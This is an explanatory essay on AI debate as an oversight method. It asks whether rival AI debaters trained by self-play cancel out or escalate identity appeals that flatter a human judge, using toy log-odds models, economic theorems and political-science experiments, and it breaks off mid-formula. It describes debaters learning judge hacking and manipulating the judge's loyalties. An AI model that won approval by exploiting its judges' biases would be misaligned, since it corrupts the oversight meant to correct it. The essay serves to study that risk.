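# Do opposing AI debaters cancel out or escalate each other's identity appeals?

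## What is an identity appeal in an AI debate, and why might an opponent help?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The verdict can serve as the reward in training, so the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped each system would expose the other's errors, so people could supervise machines that know more than they do.

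Human judges have loyalties that can affect their verdicts. A farmer, for example, may prefer an answer because it seems to come from his own kind of people, and training on his verdicts will reward a debater for giving that impression. An opponent might protect him by pointing out this appeal to his identity, or it might make a similar appeal itself.

### The debate game, and the same game without an opponent

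Suppose a town must decide whether to repair the old gas boiler in its school or install heat pumps, which use electricity to draw warmth from the outside air. The judge is a resident who sees himself as a practical countryman. He cannot work out the answer himself because it depends on how long the boiler will last, how much heat the building loses, and the prices of gas and electricity over many years.

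In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The rules let them give the same answer, though experimenters usually assign opposite sides. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge is told, for example, to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) scored each exchange by polling a weaker judge model eight times. If a debater won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and its opponent received 0.25.

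Debaters are trained by self-play, the technique behind the programs that mastered Go. One model argues both sides of many questions, and training makes its winning statements more likely and its losing ones less likely. As the model improves, each side faces a stronger opponent. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate, so the judge's habits during training also shape answers that no opponent challenges.

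A debate like this can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose the heat-pump debater objects that the repaired boiler would last only two winters. The repair debater has to respond to that objection, and if it changes the subject, it has in effect conceded. A strong opponent will choose its best objection, so an answer that survives it would probably survive the others.

To estimate how much an opponent helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can only question it. They usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Judges tend to do badly with consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), AI judges did better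 with debate than with consultancy on every task, and a consultant that could choose its own side convinced the judge equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not rise after a consultancy.

Rebuttal may not have caused that gap, since a debate also lets the judge hear the case for both answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) tested a "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads arguments from one consultant for each answer and neither consultant sees the other's arguments. This closed most of the gap. Whether the benefit comes from rebuttal or from hearing both sides matters for appeals to loyalty, because a debater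 can point out an opponent's appeal only if it can see the appeal and reply, whereas two rival appeals could offset each other without any reply.

### What counts as an identity appeal

An identity appeal is an attempt to win the judge's agreement by tying an answer to a group he belongs to or dislikes, instead of to evidence. In the school debate, the repair debater might tell the judge: "People round here fix what they've got. Heat pumps are for city folk who have never held a spanner." The heat-pump debater could make one too: "A real countryman looks after his own. He doesn't sit waiting on a gas company in some far-off office." Neither remark is evidence about what either system would cost or how well it would heat the classrooms.

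Exposure is a reply that points this out to the judge. The heat-pump debater could answer the remark about spanners by saying, "My opponent is flattering you as a man who fixes things. You still haven't heard what the repair costs or how many winters it would last."

A statement can mention a group without being an identity appeal. "The village loses power several times each winter, and heat pumps stop when the power does" is about the people who live there, but it is also evidence that the opponent can contest, for instance by replying that a modern gas boiler also needs electricity for its pump and controls. "Farm families would pay the largest share of the cost" is a claim about who bears the burden. Talk about values can also be relevant. If the town cares most about its bills over the next three years, that is a reason to look harder at the repair. A rough test is to delete the group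 from the sentence and see whether any reason remains.

Philosophers have long known this move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a version of *ad populum* called "playing to the gallery", in which a speaker arouses an audience's prejudices and emotions instead of giving good evidence. It adds that appeals to pity, or even threats, can bear on what someone should do, and that they go wrong mainly when a speaker offers them as grounds for believing something. The school question involves both a decision and a belief. If the judge on reflection values keeping old things going, that may count a little towards repairing the boiler, but it is not evidence that the boiler will last ten winters.

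Political scientists use a wider category, the group appeal. Huber and Haselmayer, in *Promising Links*, define it as a message that names a social group and sides with it or against it, and they separate it from policy appeals, which concern issues and positions. A group appeal may come with a policy that would help the group, so many group appeals are not identity appeals in the sense used here. The closest match is the "symbolic" appeal, which offers no policy. Dassonneville, Stubager and Thau (2025), in *How group appeals shape candidate support*, showed British voters an imaginary candidate who promised to put workers first but named no measure for doing so. Working-class respondents rated this candidate about 1.6 points higher on a 0–10 scale than respondents who had read only the candidate's name and party. But voters have some reason to care whose side a representative is on, while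 a judge deciding about a boiler has no such reason to care whether his adviser likes country people.

Debaters will often combine flattery and evidence in the same sentence. Huber, Meyer and Wagner (2024), in *Social group appeals in party rhetoric*, found that adding a group appeal to a policy statement changed how voters evaluated it and made opinion more polarized. The label "identity appeal" therefore fits a clause better than a whole speech.

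The definition also doesn't depend on what the debater intends. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses their capacity to reason. Identity appeals mostly bypass reasoning too, but a debater could learn to use them in training simply because they won debates, without doing so deliberately.

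### The case for protection

The 2018 proposal rests on one claim: in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while the honest debater needs to find only one place where it breaks. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth, as convincingly as they can, at every Nash equilibrium of the game. (A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own alone.)

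They support the claim with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let H stand for the judge, treated as a quick procedure that reads a question q and some arguments and returns 1 if he accepts Alice's answer. With Alice as the only adviser, she wins if

∃x H(q, x) = 1,

that is, if there is some argument x that the judge accepts. Add Bob, who may reply with any argument y, and the condition becomes

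∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice now needs an argument that survives every reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question, perfect players can lead a suitable judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

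In the school example, the formula shows why an opponent might help. In consultancy, the line about city folk only has to work on a judge who hears nothing else, while in a debate it must also work after Bob has exposed it. But H represents what the judge actually does. If he keeps favouring the flatterer after the exposure, the "for all" gives no protection, because Bob has no winning reply.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit was in an image, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that they revealed in turn. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater faced a liar who had to commit to a false digit in advance. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on 8s and 9s, while the judge's errors on random pixels were more scattered.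 This was probably because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one could not refute a claim that the digit was an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

As a second safeguard, Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater reveals, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Our countryman would then vote against the repair debater for the remark about city folk, although he might still think repair the better plan. That verdict could be wrong about the boiler but still useful in training, because it penalises such remarks.

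The rule is hard for a judge to apply, as the paper acknowledges. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the other. For example, the opponent could easily attack a false figure for the repair, but the compliment to people who fix things could still sway the judge.

### The doubt about belief bias

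Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, whatever its logic. Section 5.1 of the 2018 paper describes a case in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters know are true but the judge does not believe. The paper's possible remedies include majority votes of several judges, training, and instructions to focus on what is known instead of what one believes. According to the paper, debaters who play well would probably also learn to influence the bias themselves. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether it is easier for a debater to weaken the judge's bias or strengthen it.

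An opponent therefore helps only if a reply that weakens a bias wins more than a remark that feeds it, which is the break-even condition. Experiments give some reason to worry. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length together moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, though none of the devices was an identity appeal. Training that rewards such exploits leads to judge hacking, in which a debater wins through a systematic error of the judge instead of by being right.

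Competition tempts a debater to flatter the judge, but it also rewards the opponent for objecting. Removing the competition would not be a safe solution, because if both debaters were rewarded for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent falsehood and neither would gain by accusing the other.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. If a biased judge is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias, debates could end up unbiased, but if the judge is happy to accept statements that reinforce the bias, debates could be more biased than the judge's first thoughts. This suggests that debate helps when judging ability is above some threshold and harms when it is below. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and warn that it could vary widely between questions.

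They also list in-group bias among human failings, and one of their examples of misleading AI behaviour is a system that learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing. To test whether debate strengthens or weakens such bias, they propose building on a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. The experiment sent employers about 5,000 résumés under randomly chosen white-sounding or African American-sounding names and found that the name affected the chance of a reply. If two debaters argued over each résumé before it was judged, an argument against a candidate that drew on the name might look so plainly racist that some judges would reject it.

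That case is encouraging for exposure, but it is probably an easy one. Most people agree that a name should not decide who gets an interview, so the opponent can appeal to a rule the judge already holds. People are not ashamed of being practical countrymen, so the judge of the school debate may hear the exposure as an insult to people like him, or as a clever way of changing the subject. Researchers do not appear to have run an experiment in which two AI debaters both make identity appeals, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

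The school debate could go four ways. First, exposing the flattery could work. The judge, a little annoyed by it, asks for the figures, and debaters trained on his verdicts learn to leave such remarks out. Second, the appeals could offset each other. One debater appeals to the judge as someone who mends things, the other as someone who looks after his own, and the two appeals influence him equally, so his verdict doesn't change. He may still be worse off if they crowd out what he needed to hear about the boiler. Third, the debaters could escalate, each making more or stronger appeals because the other does or because such appeals win. Fourth, the side whose answer already fits the judge's loyalties could have a lasting advantage. Repairing an old boiler already sounds like something a practical countryman would do, and using the same model on both sides makes the debaters equally skilled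 without removing that advantage. These outcomes can also mix. For example, two debaters might escalate equally, so that they argue mostly about who is a real countryman but the verdict stays the same.

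## Under what conditions would rival appeals cancel, and when would they multiply?

A small model can illustrate what separates the four possible endings of the school debate. Its numbers are round and arbitrary, and nobody appears to have measured the real values in an AI debate. Suppose heat pumps are the better choice for the school, but repairing the boiler is the congenial side, meaning the answer that fits the judge's loyalties before he hears any argument.

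The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so that 0 means an even chance, 1 means about 73% and −1 means about 27%. The judge's log-odds for heat pumps are

L = m + (a_H − a_R) + d.

Here m is the net weight of the evidence the judge has heard. The terms a_H and a_R are the pushes that the heat-pump and repair debaters get from their identity appeals. The congeniality term d is the judge's lean before the debate, which is zero or negative in this example because any lean he has is towards repair.

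Economists use similar formulas for lawsuits and lobbying. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, modelled a court that hears two sides and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The verdict depended on the truth, the audience's biases and the resources each side spent, which correspond roughly to m, d and the two a terms. Bayes' rule also explains why evidence and prior lean add up on the log-odds scale. But both sides in that court spent their resources on evidence, and identity appeals contain none, so adding a_H and a_R to the sum is an assumption about psychology.

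### When an appeal pays

Take the repair debater's remark that heat pumps are for city folk. If the judge does not recognise it as flattery, his log-odds move by k towards repair. If he does recognise it, either by himself or because the opponent exposes it, they move by r the other way. Let p be the chance that he recognises it. On average the remark gains

(1 − p)k − pr,

which is positive as long as

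p < k/(k + r).

When k = 0.5 and r = 1, this condition puts the break-even point at one third. Flattery therefore helps a debater if the judge catches one such remark in five, but hurts if the judge catches two in five. The same calculation applies to the heat-pump debater's line about a real countryman looking after his own. Both sides make identity appeals if the judge's catch rate is below the break-even point, and neither does if it is above.

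An opponent helps by raising p, the chance that the judge recognises such a remark. Suppose the judge would catch 20% of these remarks alone and 40% with an opponent there to expose them. That takes p past one third, so debaters trained on his verdicts stop flattering him. If the opponent instead raises p from 5% to 25%, the average gain from a remark falls from 0.425 to 0.125 but stays positive, so training still rewards flattery. Experiments would be needed to find out how often real judges recognise such remarks.

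The break-even point also depends on the penalty r. If the judge hears the exposure as an insult to country people, r may be only 0.25, and the break-even point rises to two thirds. If he follows an instruction to punish any misleading behaviour the opponent reveals, as Irving and colleagues proposed, r might be 2, and the break-even point falls to 20%.

Appeals multiply when each additional one still benefits the debater making it. Later appeals are probably easier to notice, so suppose the judge has a 10% chance of recognising a debater's first appeal, 20% for its second, and so on. If an appeal is worth making only when the chance of recognition is below one third, each debater makes three. If the threshold is two thirds, each makes six.

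Identity appeals could spread through self-play simply because they win, without either debater retaliating against the other. In a simple model, two evenly matched debaters each choose only whether to appeal. If both appeal or neither does, neither has an edge. If only one appeals, it gains some amount g and its opponent loses g. When g is positive, a debater should appeal whatever the other does, since it gains g if its opponent refrains and avoids losing g if its opponent appeals. When g is negative, it should refrain whatever the other does. Retaliation may still matter if the debaters are unevenly matched or can choose how strongly to appeal.

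Training might also cycle. Irving and colleagues worry that two debaters who have become honest could forget how to point out lies, and that one could then go back to lying and win for a while. Similarly, once debaters stop making identity appeals, they get no practice at exposing them, so p could drift back below the break-even point and the appeals could return. Training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles.

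Using a single value of k is also a simplification. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had an AI model try to change people's minds in short conversations and recorded their beliefs after each message. One cluster of 44 people hardly changed their beliefs, while another of 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. Emotional language had no clear link with persuasion on average, but the people who were persuaded more had tended to receive more of it. These conversations had no opposing persuader, and emotional language is a broader category than identity appeals. Still, an average k could hide a group of very susceptible judges. Suppose k is 1 for half of all judges and 0 for the rest, with r = 1 for everyone. A debater that cannot tell the two groups apart breaks even when p is one third,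 as before, but one that can will keep flattering the susceptible half until p reaches one half.

### Why offsetting appeals can still do harm

If both debaters flatter the judge equally, a_H and a_R cancel, and the log-odds return to m + d. With m = 1 and no prior lean, the better case wins 73% of the time, the same as if both debaters kept to the evidence.

But appeals take up room that evidence could have filled, and the judge may remember the jibe about spanners and forget the fuel prices. This crowding out shrinks m in the model. If two equal appeals crowd out half the weight of the merits, the judge gets 38% of his verdicts wrong instead of 27%, even though neither appeal has an advantage over the other.

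A judge who leans towards repair fares worse. The table gives the chance that heat pumps win when m = 1.

| What the debaters do | No lean (d = 0) | Lean towards repair (d = −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the evidence | 73% | 57% |
| Equal appeals, no crowding out | 73% | 57% |
| Equal appeals that crowd out half the merits | 62% | 45% |

At 45%, the judge is less likely to pick the better case than a coin toss would be, because the appeals have removed half of the evidence but left his lean unchanged. With these numbers, the better case is more likely to lose than win once the appeals crowd out more than 30% of the merits.

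Exposing an appeal also takes up debate time. If the heat-pump debater uses a turn to explain to the judge how he is being flattered, it has one fewer turn to discuss heat loss and gas prices. The judge may therefore hear less evidence even when the exposure succeeds.

Appeals that cancel on average may not cancel in a given debate. If the judge has a 20% chance of recognising each appeal, he will catch exactly one of the two in 32% of debates, and his log-odds will then shift by 1.5 against the debater he caught. These shifts are equally likely to hurt either side, but they still lower the better case's win rate from 73% to about 71%, because a shift against the stronger side reduces its chance of winning by more than an equal shift in its favour raises it.

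### Why the debaters would not agree to stop

Two AI debaters' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so no agreement to drop identity appeals could benefit them both. This distinguishes their situation from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated. Two companies whose advertising campaigns cancel out are sometimes in that position, since both would save money by stopping, but the debaters have no such spending to cut.

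With a neutral judge, the heat-pump debater has a 73% chance of winning and the repair debater 27% if neither makes identity appeals. If both make appeals that lead the judge to ignore half the merits, the chances are 62% and 38%. The repair debater gains the 11 points its opponent loses, so it would refuse a truce even if someone offered to enforce one. The appeals harm the judge, who wanted the right answer and is not one of the players, and the people who later rely on a model trained on his verdicts. Any restraint has to come from outside the game, for example from the researchers who write the rules and instruct the judge.

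Crowding out also gives the two sides different incentives to flatter, because it helps the debater with the weaker case and hurts the other. Suppose each appeal removes a weight c from the merits, whether or not the judge recognises the appeal. The weaker side's break-even point then rises to (k + c)/(k + r), and the stronger side's falls to (k − c)/(k + r). With k = 0.5, r = 1 and c = 0.25, these are 50% and 17%. If the judge recognises between 17% and 50% of appeals, only the debater with the weaker case has a reason to make one.

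A judge who understood this could take an identity appeal as a sign of a weak case, which would raise r and discourage such appeals further. But the sign is useful only within that range. A judge who recognises fewer than 17% of appeals will hear them from both sides, and so will learn nothing from who makes them.

A debater who is losing has another reason to take the risk. Irving and colleagues compare such a debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which worsens the expected score but improves the odds of an upset. The formula k/(k + r) leaves this out because it averages log-odds, whereas a debater's expected reward under win-or-lose scoring depends on its chance of winning. Using that chance instead, with m = 1, no prior lean, no crowding out and an opponent who makes no appeals, moves the break-even point from one third to about 42% for the weaker side and 27%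 for the stronger. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could award graded scores instead of a win or loss, so that a debater would no longer gain from a gamble that worsens its average score.

### What economists have proved about competing persuaders

Economists have studied contests like this for decades and have proved several theorems in favour of competition. The theorems differ mainly in their assumptions about the audience and about what the persuaders can say.

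*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) considers persuaders who can withhold verifiable information but cannot fake it. A decision maker who is sophisticated and well informed, including about the persuaders' aims, may not need competition between them, because she can treat silence as a bad sign. Competition is not enough in general for a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but she needs less knowledge and sophistication if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. AI debate seems to fit this exception, because the heat-pump debater has an incentive to report any fact that damages the case for repair.

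*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) assumes an audience that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and finds that competition between persuaders can either increase or reduce what the audience learns. If, roughly, each persuader can add whatever information the others have left out, competition never leaves the audience worse informed than collusion would.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) proves a stronger result for such games: apart from special cases, a Bayesian audience learns the whole truth in every equilibrium. The argument resembles the case for debate. Either persuader could reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get from full disclosure. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that either. If the audience were still uncertain, at least one persuader could usually do better by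 sending a more decisive signal. The result fails when the persuaders can offer only a very limited range of evidence, and competition can then leave the audience knowing less.

The general idea has some laboratory support. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information in turn, and found that the two revealed more in total.

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) contains the most encouraging theorem for a judge with loyalties. Its jury starts out biased and naively treats evidence selected by the litigants as if it were a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. In terms of the model above, the prior lean d no longer affects the decision.

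None of these results covers identity appeals, because the theorems are about information and the remark about city folk contains none. Either debater can make such a remark, whether or not they are right about the boiler, whereas statistical evidence is presumably easier to find for the side that is right. An audience that followed Bayes' rule would ignore the remark, so k would be zero and an appeal would just waste a turn. The worry about AI debate applies to judges for whom k is positive.

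Crowding out also breaks the assumption that a persuader can always reveal the truth if it wants to, because an AI debater has only a few short statements and a judge who cannot check most of what it tells him. Penalties for lying would not solve the problem. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on two well-informed rivals when the penalties for misreporting are high enough to deter it, but they would not deter an appeal like "people round here fix what they've got", which may be true. The theorems give some reason to expect debate to bring out the evidence in m, but none to expect it to remove the appeals.

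*A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) assumes a less careful audience. The public picks whichever combination of policy and story about cause and effect makes it feel most hopeful. In the main example, people argue over whether to take a tough or a soft line towards a hostile foreign regime, although neither line affects whether the regime falls. One story is that a soft line will weaken the nationalism that keeps the regime in power. The rival story is that weak nationalism is an opportunity that a tough line could exploit.

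Both stories persist because each becomes less misleading as the policy it supports becomes more common, which leaves room for its rival. People with correct beliefs would all choose the same ideal policy, but this public divides between two policies, equally far from the ideal on opposite sides. The stories still do not quite balance, and the public takes the tough action about 59% of the time, when its ideal is 50%, because the story behind the tough policy also exaggerates how well the existing policy works.

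It is unclear how well this describes real people. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, calls the model insightful but says its empirical accuracy is contested. The model also contains only one representative citizen, so it has no groups to appeal to. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022) adds several social groups and finds that false stories can hold coalitions together, including "tribal" stories that could not arise with a single citizen. These stories are closer to identity appeals, but a coalition of voters is still very different from one judge reading a debate.

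Eliaz and Spiegler give an example of two stories in which the data behind each story refute the other. A critical listener might distrust both and look for better evidence. Eliaz and Spiegler think it equally natural to conclude that both are wrong and stay with the more hopeful one, especially in politics, where one person's opinion changes little. The judge of the school debate has more at stake, since he lives in the town and his verdict decides the winner. But a person paid to judge hundreds of debates about other people's schools has much less at stake. After hearing each debater expose the other's flattery, such a judge might well decide that both are equally bad and choose the answer he liked in the first place.

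## Do opposing identity appeals cancel when people hear both?

In the log-odds model, two equal and opposing appeals cancel by subtraction, but that is only an assumption about how people think. The political scientist Samara Klar ran perhaps the closest test of this assumption, on people whose own loyalties conflicted.

### Parents who are also Democrats

Klar's *The Influence of Competing Identity Primes on Political Preferences* (2013) reports a survey experiment on American parents who identify as Democrats. In a summary for The Society Pages, she explains that she picked three issues on which the two identities tend to conflict. Parents tend to want more military spending, while Democrats want less. Parents favour harsh prison sentences for sex offenders, while Democrats prefer rehabilitation programmes. In a recession, parents worry more about the deficit their children will inherit,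 while Democrats support welfare spending.

Klar's survey used primes, cues that bring an identity to mind before someone answers a question. The mildest primes only reminded people that they were parents or Democrats. Others stressed the group's efficacy (its power to get things done) or warned that it was under threat.

When Klar reminded people equally of both identities, their preferences didn't change. Stressing the efficacy of one identity had more influence than simply mentioning the other. Threatening one identity outweighed both mentioning the other and stressing its efficacy.

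When Klar told people only that their party's principles were in danger, they strongly supported Democratic policies. When she told them only that parents' concerns were in danger, they instead supported policies to protect their children, regardless of how those policies affected the party. People who faced an equal threat to both identities became ambivalent and lost any strong preference.

Ambivalence would do little harm if the judge still weighed the evidence, but Klar warns that people who feel two equal threats may withdraw from the question. A judge has to give a verdict, so he might withdraw by reading less carefully. The threats would then have made him pay less attention to the evidence, even though they cancelled each other out.

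Klar's respondents gave opinions on policy questions, which have no correct answer, and no one was arguing with them. She also set the strength of each prime. Her experiment is good evidence that equal appeals can cancel, but it cannot show whether two debaters who each want to win would produce equal appeals.

### What this means for a debater's reply

Suppose the judge of the school debate also has a child at the school. The repair debater tells him, "City people want to wipe out the way we do things here." This threatens his identity as someone from the country. If the heat-pump debater answers, "You're a father too," that only reminds him of another identity, and Klar's results suggest that the threat would sway him more. A matching reply would threaten his identity as a father, with something like "They're gambling with your children."

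In a hypothetical example, a threat moves the judge's log-odds by 1 and a reminder moves them by 0.5. As before, the evidence favours heat pumps by m = 1. The judge has no prior lean and recognises none of these remarks as appeals. If the opposing debater makes a threat, heat pumps win 50% of the time when their debater ignores the threat, 62% when it answers with a reminder, and 73% when it answers with an equal threat.

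A new fact that moved the judge by 1 would also bring heat pumps back to 73%, and it would leave him better informed. The debater's choice therefore depends partly on whether it has any strong evidence left. It could also draw the judge's attention to the threat, a reply that Klar did not test.

To counter with a rival identity, a debater needs one that the judge holds and that favours its answer. Parenthood is an obvious candidate, and politicians often appeal to it. Klar counted 48 mentions of parents by Barack Obama and Mitt Romney in their 2012 presidential debates. But some judges will have no second identity that helps. The debater can also argue about what the first identity requires, as the heat-pump debater does when it says that a real countryman looks after his own. Klar's experiment is a poorer guide to this kind of reply because her primes made two identities compete, rather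 than two readings of one identity.

### What happens when arguments compete

There is more research on competing frames, which are arguments that stress different aspects of an issue. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether to allow a rally by a group with extreme views. The question stressed free speech for some people, the risk of violence for others, and both for a third group. People who read one frame moved towards the side it supported, even against their usual principles. People who read both were more likely to take the side that matched their principles. The same thing happened when the issue was government spending on the poor and the frames were giving people a chance to get ahead and higher taxes.

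This is good for elections, since voters are entitled to act on their principles, but it is less clearly good for a debate about a boiler. If hearing both sides returns the judge to an outlook that already favours repair, the competing appeals have cancelled but he is still biased towards repair.

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) varied the strength of the frames. For one of its two experiments, about a proposal to limit urban growth, the researchers chose strong and weak arguments based on other people's earlier ratings. The strong argument for the proposal was that it would preserve open space, and the strong argument against it was that it would raise housing costs. The weak argument for it was that it would build a sense of community, and the weak argument against it was that ordinary voters lacked the expertise to decide.

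Two strong opposing frames roughly cancelled, leaving average opinion close to that of people who had read neither. A strong frame beat a weak one, and the weak one sometimes pushed people further towards the other side. A frame's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. A debater with only a weak identity appeal might therefore do better not to use it.

"Strong" here means convincing to the people who rated the arguments. Chong and Druckman caution that a strong frame need not be sound, so a jibe about city folk could count as strong if enough people found it persuasive. The researchers also chose which frames to pair, as in Klar's experiment. But in the school debate, the repair debater can easily come up with a line about mending things, and the heat-pump debater may have nothing as good.

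### Whether loyalty blocks evidence or adds to it

The model adds identity appeals and evidence as separate terms. If an appeal also made the judge less responsive to evidence, two equal, opposing appeals would do harm even if they took up no debate time.

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports an experiment in which Americans read strong and weak arguments about offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to offer legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Some participants also learned which party was on which side, and some of those read that the two parties were far apart. Participants tended to side with the stronger argument, even against their own party, unless they had read that the parties were far apart. Those who had read this followed their party whichever argument was stronger, and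 were more confident in the opinions they reached.

The line "Heat pumps are for city folk" makes the question sound like a fight between two groups, much as news of polarised parties does. If the line affects the judge as that news affects readers, it adds to a_R and also reduces the weight the judge gives to m. A heat-pump debater who replied with a jibe about farmers would confirm that the groups are at odds, and so could make the judge give less weight to the debater's own evidence.

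A broader experiment found no such effect. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. They told some Democrats and Republicans that their own party's leader, Joe Biden or Donald Trump, took the opposite position to the message. The leader's position changed people's attitudes, often by more than the message did, but the message still moved them about as much as it moved people who had not heard the leader's position. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, describes partisans as treating the two as separate pieces of evidence and combining them. The pattern was similar across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*,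 found that the results held under several further checks.

This supports the sum in the model. A judge who has just heard that heat pumps are for city folk may still respond to figures on fuel prices. But loyalty can decide a verdict even when the evidence has its full effect. If the judge's loyalties push him 1.5 towards repair and the evidence pushes him 1 towards heat pumps, heat pumps win only 38% of the time.

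Tappin and colleagues covered 24 issues and Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus only two, so the Tappin experiment is probably the better guide to how people usually treat a contrary argument. But it gave the leaders' positions without the supporting talking points that partisans would normally hear. An AI debater would supply those talking points while its opponent argued back, as in the Druckman experiment. Party cues are also partly information, since someone who knows little about a policy might reasonably trust a leader who shares their aims. The remark about city folk gives the judge no such information. Evidence probably keeps at least some of its weight when debaters appeal to identity, but how much it keeps when both present the question as a fight between groups is unknown.

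### Cancelling on average is different from cancelling for each judge

Chong and Druckman found that two strong frames left average opinion unchanged. This could be because no one's opinion changed, or because some people moved one way and others moved the opposite way.

Suppose half the possible judges of the school debate come from old farming families and half have moved in from the city. The repair debater mocks city folk, and the heat-pump debater mocks farmers who are stuck in the past. Together the two remarks push each farming judge 0.5 towards repair and each newcomer 0.5 towards heat pumps. With m = 1 and no prior lean, heat pumps had a 73% chance of winning with every judge before the remarks. Afterwards the chance is 62% with the farming judges and 82% with the newcomers. The verdict now depends partly on which judge the debaters get, but the average chance is 72%, so a researcher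 who looked only at averages would probably conclude that the appeals had cancelled.

In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) show how this could happen. They surveyed 12,960 Americans on ten issues, five economic and five cultural. Four questions were about facts, such as whether income inequality had grown, and six were about policies, such as abortion and the estate tax. People answered on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more progressive views.

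Before these questions, one set of participants chose the group that people like them found most threatening, from a list that included billionaires who evade taxes, Wall Street lobbyists, trade union activists and people too lazy to work. They then described the people who shared their fear and named the issues on which they expected the two camps to disagree. A second set did the same with a list of cultural enemies, which included evangelicals, supporters of the National Rifle Association, Black Lives Matter supporters and "cancel culture activists". A control group began with questions about threatening animals and chose its enemies only after answering the ten questions. Nobody received any news or arguments, so the only difference was how salient a conflict was, meaning how much it was on people's minds.

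The researchers also used people's choice of enemy to sort them into camps. People who felt threatened by billionaires counted as economic progressives, and those who felt threatened by trade unionists counted as economic conservatives. Thinking about the conflict increased disagreement between the camps by 8 to 35% relative to the control group, depending on the type of question.

The table shows how far each camp moved on all ten questions combined, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean a shift toward more progressive views. The last column weights the two camps' movements by camp size. About 60% of people were economic progressives and 54% were cultural progressives.

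| Conflict on people's minds | Conservatives moved | Progressives moved | Growth in disagreement | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | −0.13 | +0.07 | 20% | −0.01 |
| Cultural | −0.01 | +0.10 | 10% | +0.05 |

In the economic case, average opinion hardly moved because the two camps moved in opposite directions. This counts against the simpler explanation that talk of conflict frightens or angers people and so makes everyone more conservative. Party loyalty doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the camps still moved apart after Gennaioli and colleagues controlled for party and demographic background.

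Their explanation is that people who identify with a group move towards a stereotype of what the group believes. If b is what someone would believe about an issue with no group in mind, then identifying with a group changes the belief to

b + x·d.

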